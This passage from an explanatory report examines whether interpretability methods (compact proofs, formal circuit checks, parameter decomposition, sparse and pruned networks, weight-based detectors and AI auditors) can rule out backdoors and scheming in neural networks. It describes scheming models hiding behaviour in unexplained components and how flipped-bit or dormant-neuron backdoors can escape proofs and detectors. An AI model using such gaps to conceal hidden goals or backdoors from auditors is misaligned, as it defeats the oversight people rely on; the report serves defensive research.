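The best explanations at the time fell far short of both. Nanda's example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly does copy suppression, lowering the probability of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour preserved 77% of its effect. When the researchers also restricted what the head searches for to the part they thought mattered, the figure fell to 30–40%.

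Some of that shortfall may come from the test. Nanda pointed out that replacing one component can disturb later ones that rely on its usual output. Shlegeris saw no reason to rule out that the explanation was simply wrong. An auditor can't tell from the score alone which is the case, so one who blames the test might dismiss a real function that the explanation missed.

Even a neuron with a plausible label can have a large residual, which is the difference between its actual output and the output the label predicts. Nanda had studied a neuron that seems to detect French text. Greenblatt argued that if many neurons look like French detectors, they can't all be doing the same thing. Each probably does something more specific, and much of its usefulness may lie in the residual. Nanda agreed that there are several such neurons and that some matter far more than others.

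Greenblatt was most concerned about scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own aims. If researchers leave most components unexplained, scheming could take place in those. Greenblatt also considered a complete explanation, in the form of a huge program whose variables and individual steps people can understand. Unforeseen interactions between the steps could still amount to scheming unless the program was very cleanly organised, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely. As a simple example, the link from a date feature to a careless-code feature could create a backdoor even if both features are accurately described.

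Greenblatt therefore doubted that interpretability would ever justify lowering the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction in the odds would lower a probability of 10% to about 1.1%. Shlegeris likewise thought there was probably no single threshold, and that researchers should ask how much each additional share of explained features raises the odds that a model is safe.

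Finding evidence of deception could be much easier than ruling it out, because a single input that makes the model misbehave is enough evidence. Habryka hoped that researchers might ask a model an innocent question and see neurons associated with deception become active. This would miss most forms of deception, but it could serve as a warning. Greenblatt thought that a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state would work better for this purpose.

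Greenblatt also proposed a test that is in effect a search for a harmless backdoor. One team would train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever the text contains incorrect code, and another would try to discover the condition. Nanda thought the second team might be able to do this with good sparse autoencoders, by looking for surprising connections to the sadness feature. This kind of search doesn't need a complete list, but the searchers have to know which behaviour to look for.

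*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the team's later turn away from complete understanding by citing Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that study, the simple method of adding a direction to the model's internal state worked better than complex methods.

### Proofs for small models

A proof can replace the average over a sample with a statement about all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers. Each model has one attention head and no ordinary neurons, and has to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

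The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. So the largest number gets most of the attention and becomes the answer.

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running them all gives the exact accuracy. Understanding the head makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues showed that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the model is right on every such input built from a list of four numbers, it is also right on the list itself.

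Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations. To remain valid, they have to assume that whatever the approximation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved | Inputs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | none |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
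| Use worst-case estimates for some steps | 2 million | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Also approximate the path that bypasses the attention head | 2 million | 63.3% | 6.2 million |
| The same approximation, with a standard error estimate | 2 million | 0.0003% | nearly all |

The last two rows differ only in how the proof handles the leftover error. That error is small in practice, but a proof has to allow for errors from several matrices combining in the worst way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, which would make the problem worse in deeper models.

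The method gives a valid bound for any weights in a model of this design, so an auditor can rerun it after a suspected change. If a flipped bit made the model wrong on 10% of inputs, the proved accuracy could be at most 90%. But a backdoor triggered by one particular number in the first position affects at most 1/64 of inputs, or 1.6%. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, so it can't rule out such a backdoor.

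In this small model, the auditor could run all 790,000 open inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible texts of only four tokens, so a similar proportion of open inputs would be far too many to check.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the method to other toy networks, which add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier explanations had treated the ReLU layer as a black box or described it by running every input through it. The paper explains how the layer computes its result and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

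*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that combine symmetries, such as the rotations of a solid. It converts its own explanation of these networks and earlier ones into proofs. The new explanation gave better guarantees with less computation, and the paper argues that the earlier ones do not fully explain the models. Researchers can therefore think they have explained even a tiny network when they haven't.

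*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations produced by any method, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that even a statement validly proved about a network's exact mathematics may not hold when a real computer runs the network with rounded arithmetic.

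### Agreement over a region of inputs

A proof can also cover every input in a chosen region, without taking an average. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image networks. To check a circuit, researchers normally hold everything outside it at fixed values and compare its output with the full network's on a set of samples. Hadad and colleagues require that

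‖circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* within a distance ε of a given example.

They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. An existing verification program, which proves mathematical statements about networks, can bound the difference between the circuit's output and the network's. In their experiments, even tiny changes to the input could make circuits found from samples disagree with the network.

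Within the region, such a proof rules out any trigger that changes the network's output by much more than it changes the circuit's. A backdoor triggered there would have to be in the circuit, where researchers could study it. But a white patch that changes nine pixels from 0 to 1 is far outside a region where each pixel may change by only 0.01.

Researchers could instead choose a region where the nine pixels take any value and the others stay fixed. That region would cover all 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patches at that position, but only for one photograph. If someone flipped a bit to create a backdoor, trying the proof again would fail for regions that contain the trigger and could still succeed for the rest. Hadad and colleagues worked with standard test networks from the verification literature, which are much smaller than modern language models.

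### Parts that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the network's activity. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in 2025. They write the complete set of weights *W* as a sum,

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ,

and train the parts so that each is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. In a later version by Bushnaq and colleagues, each part is a rank-one piece of a single matrix.

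A sparse autoencoder can fail to reproduce some of a network's internal state, and its list of features then omits that information. Splitting the network's weights into parts that add up exactly to the original weights cannot leave anything out. For example, the one-bit backdoor in a ResNet-18 raised a weight by 1.6, so at least one part would have to contain that increase.

In practice, training matches the sum only approximately, and averaging the error over all the weights can again hide the change. In a network with 11.2 million weights, omitting the 1.6 adds 1.6² / 11,200,000 ≈ 0.0000002 to the mean squared error. An auditor would find the omission immediately by looking for the largest mismatch in any single weight.

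Once a part includes the extra 1.6, the auditor has to recognise what it does. That part might already handle the same neuron on ordinary images, and its description would still fit those images. If the trigger circuit had its own part, that part would appear inactive on every input the researchers had collected, which would be a reason to examine it. A complete decomposition could therefore rule out a backdoor only if researchers also understood how the parts behave, alone and together, on inputs they had not collected.

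The 2025 papers tested the method on toy networks. Bushnaq's very early results are for GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights and is still tiny compared with current language models.

### Sparse and pruned networks

Another option is to build a network that is easier to explain. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. Many of these circuits were small enough to read connection by connection.

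If researchers explained every connection in such a model, they could rule out a backdoor that needs a connection of its own. But Gao and colleagues explained circuits only for selected tasks, and an explanation of how a model closes quotations doesn't cover its other behaviour. Sparser models were also less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

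Some one-bit changes would be easy to see in a sparse network. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a zero weight changes it to 2, which creates a new connection. An auditor with a list of the original connections would notice it. Flipping a bit in a non-zero weight adds no connection, so the auditor would have to compare the weights' values as well.

Pruning could also make an existing network easier to explain. Researchers would remove every part that seems idle, explain what remains, and let people use only the pruned version. This would probably remove some backdoors too. Zeng and colleagues note that the dormant neurons they edit are natural candidates for pruning, but that this does not show whether a particular pruning method would remove the backdoor.

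A backdoor that shares active neurons with ordinary functions would survive pruning, as Hong and colleagues' hand-made backdoors did. A flipped bit would also survive if the pruned network kept the weight containing it. Pruning also leaves a great deal to explain, since even the version of LLaMA-2-7B that kept only 1% of its weights had nearly 70 million. Nobody seems to have explained everything that remains in a pruned language model.

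It is important that people use the pruned network and not the original. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₂ |
| 2 and 3 | *x*₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The duplicates cancel each other, so the answer always equals *x*₂. Component 1 alone reproduces this answer on every input, and so do components 2 and 4 together. Each of these circuits accounts perfectly for the network's behaviour but leaves at least four components without a role. An attacker who can edit the original network could use those components for something else.

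### Audits as evidence

An explanation that cannot rule out a backdoor can still be evidence against one, and so can an audit that does not explain how the network works. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise their edits from the weights alone, without a clean copy for comparison. They used 114 edited versions of three language models and 103 unedited public models.

An AI agent built a detector that looks for neurons in the last layer whose weights are unusually large or small. The full version adds three signs that follow from how this type of edit works. Zeng and colleagues fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only the signs the agent had found, it flagged as many edited models but also 32.3% of the clean ones.

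These rates would not be good enough for a website that distributes models. Suppose it offers 100,000 models and 100 of them contain such an edit. The detector would flag about 91 of the edited models and 9,670 clean ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would contain the edit. A model that passed would have roughly a one in 10,500 chance of containing it, down from one in 1,000 before the test.

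Three false alarms out of 31 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The edited test models also had the same three base models and the same kind of edit as the ones used to fit the detector. Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on other kinds of edit, such as a flipped bit, which changes a single weight. It scores the overall size of a neuron's weights, and one weight among thousands usually contributes little to that.

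Better detectors may help, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient method can reliably detect certain backdoors in image classifiers from their weights. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each model directly. The auditors had up to two hours, could inspect the weights and run the model, and did not know the trigger or where an edit might be.

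| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from either auditor was strong evidence that a model had been edited. Astra flagged 83 edited models and one clean one, so its flag multiplies the odds of an edit by about 75. Astra never judged a model clean. Opus did, but 47 of the models it judged clean had been edited, so that verdict divides the odds of an edit by only about 2.3.
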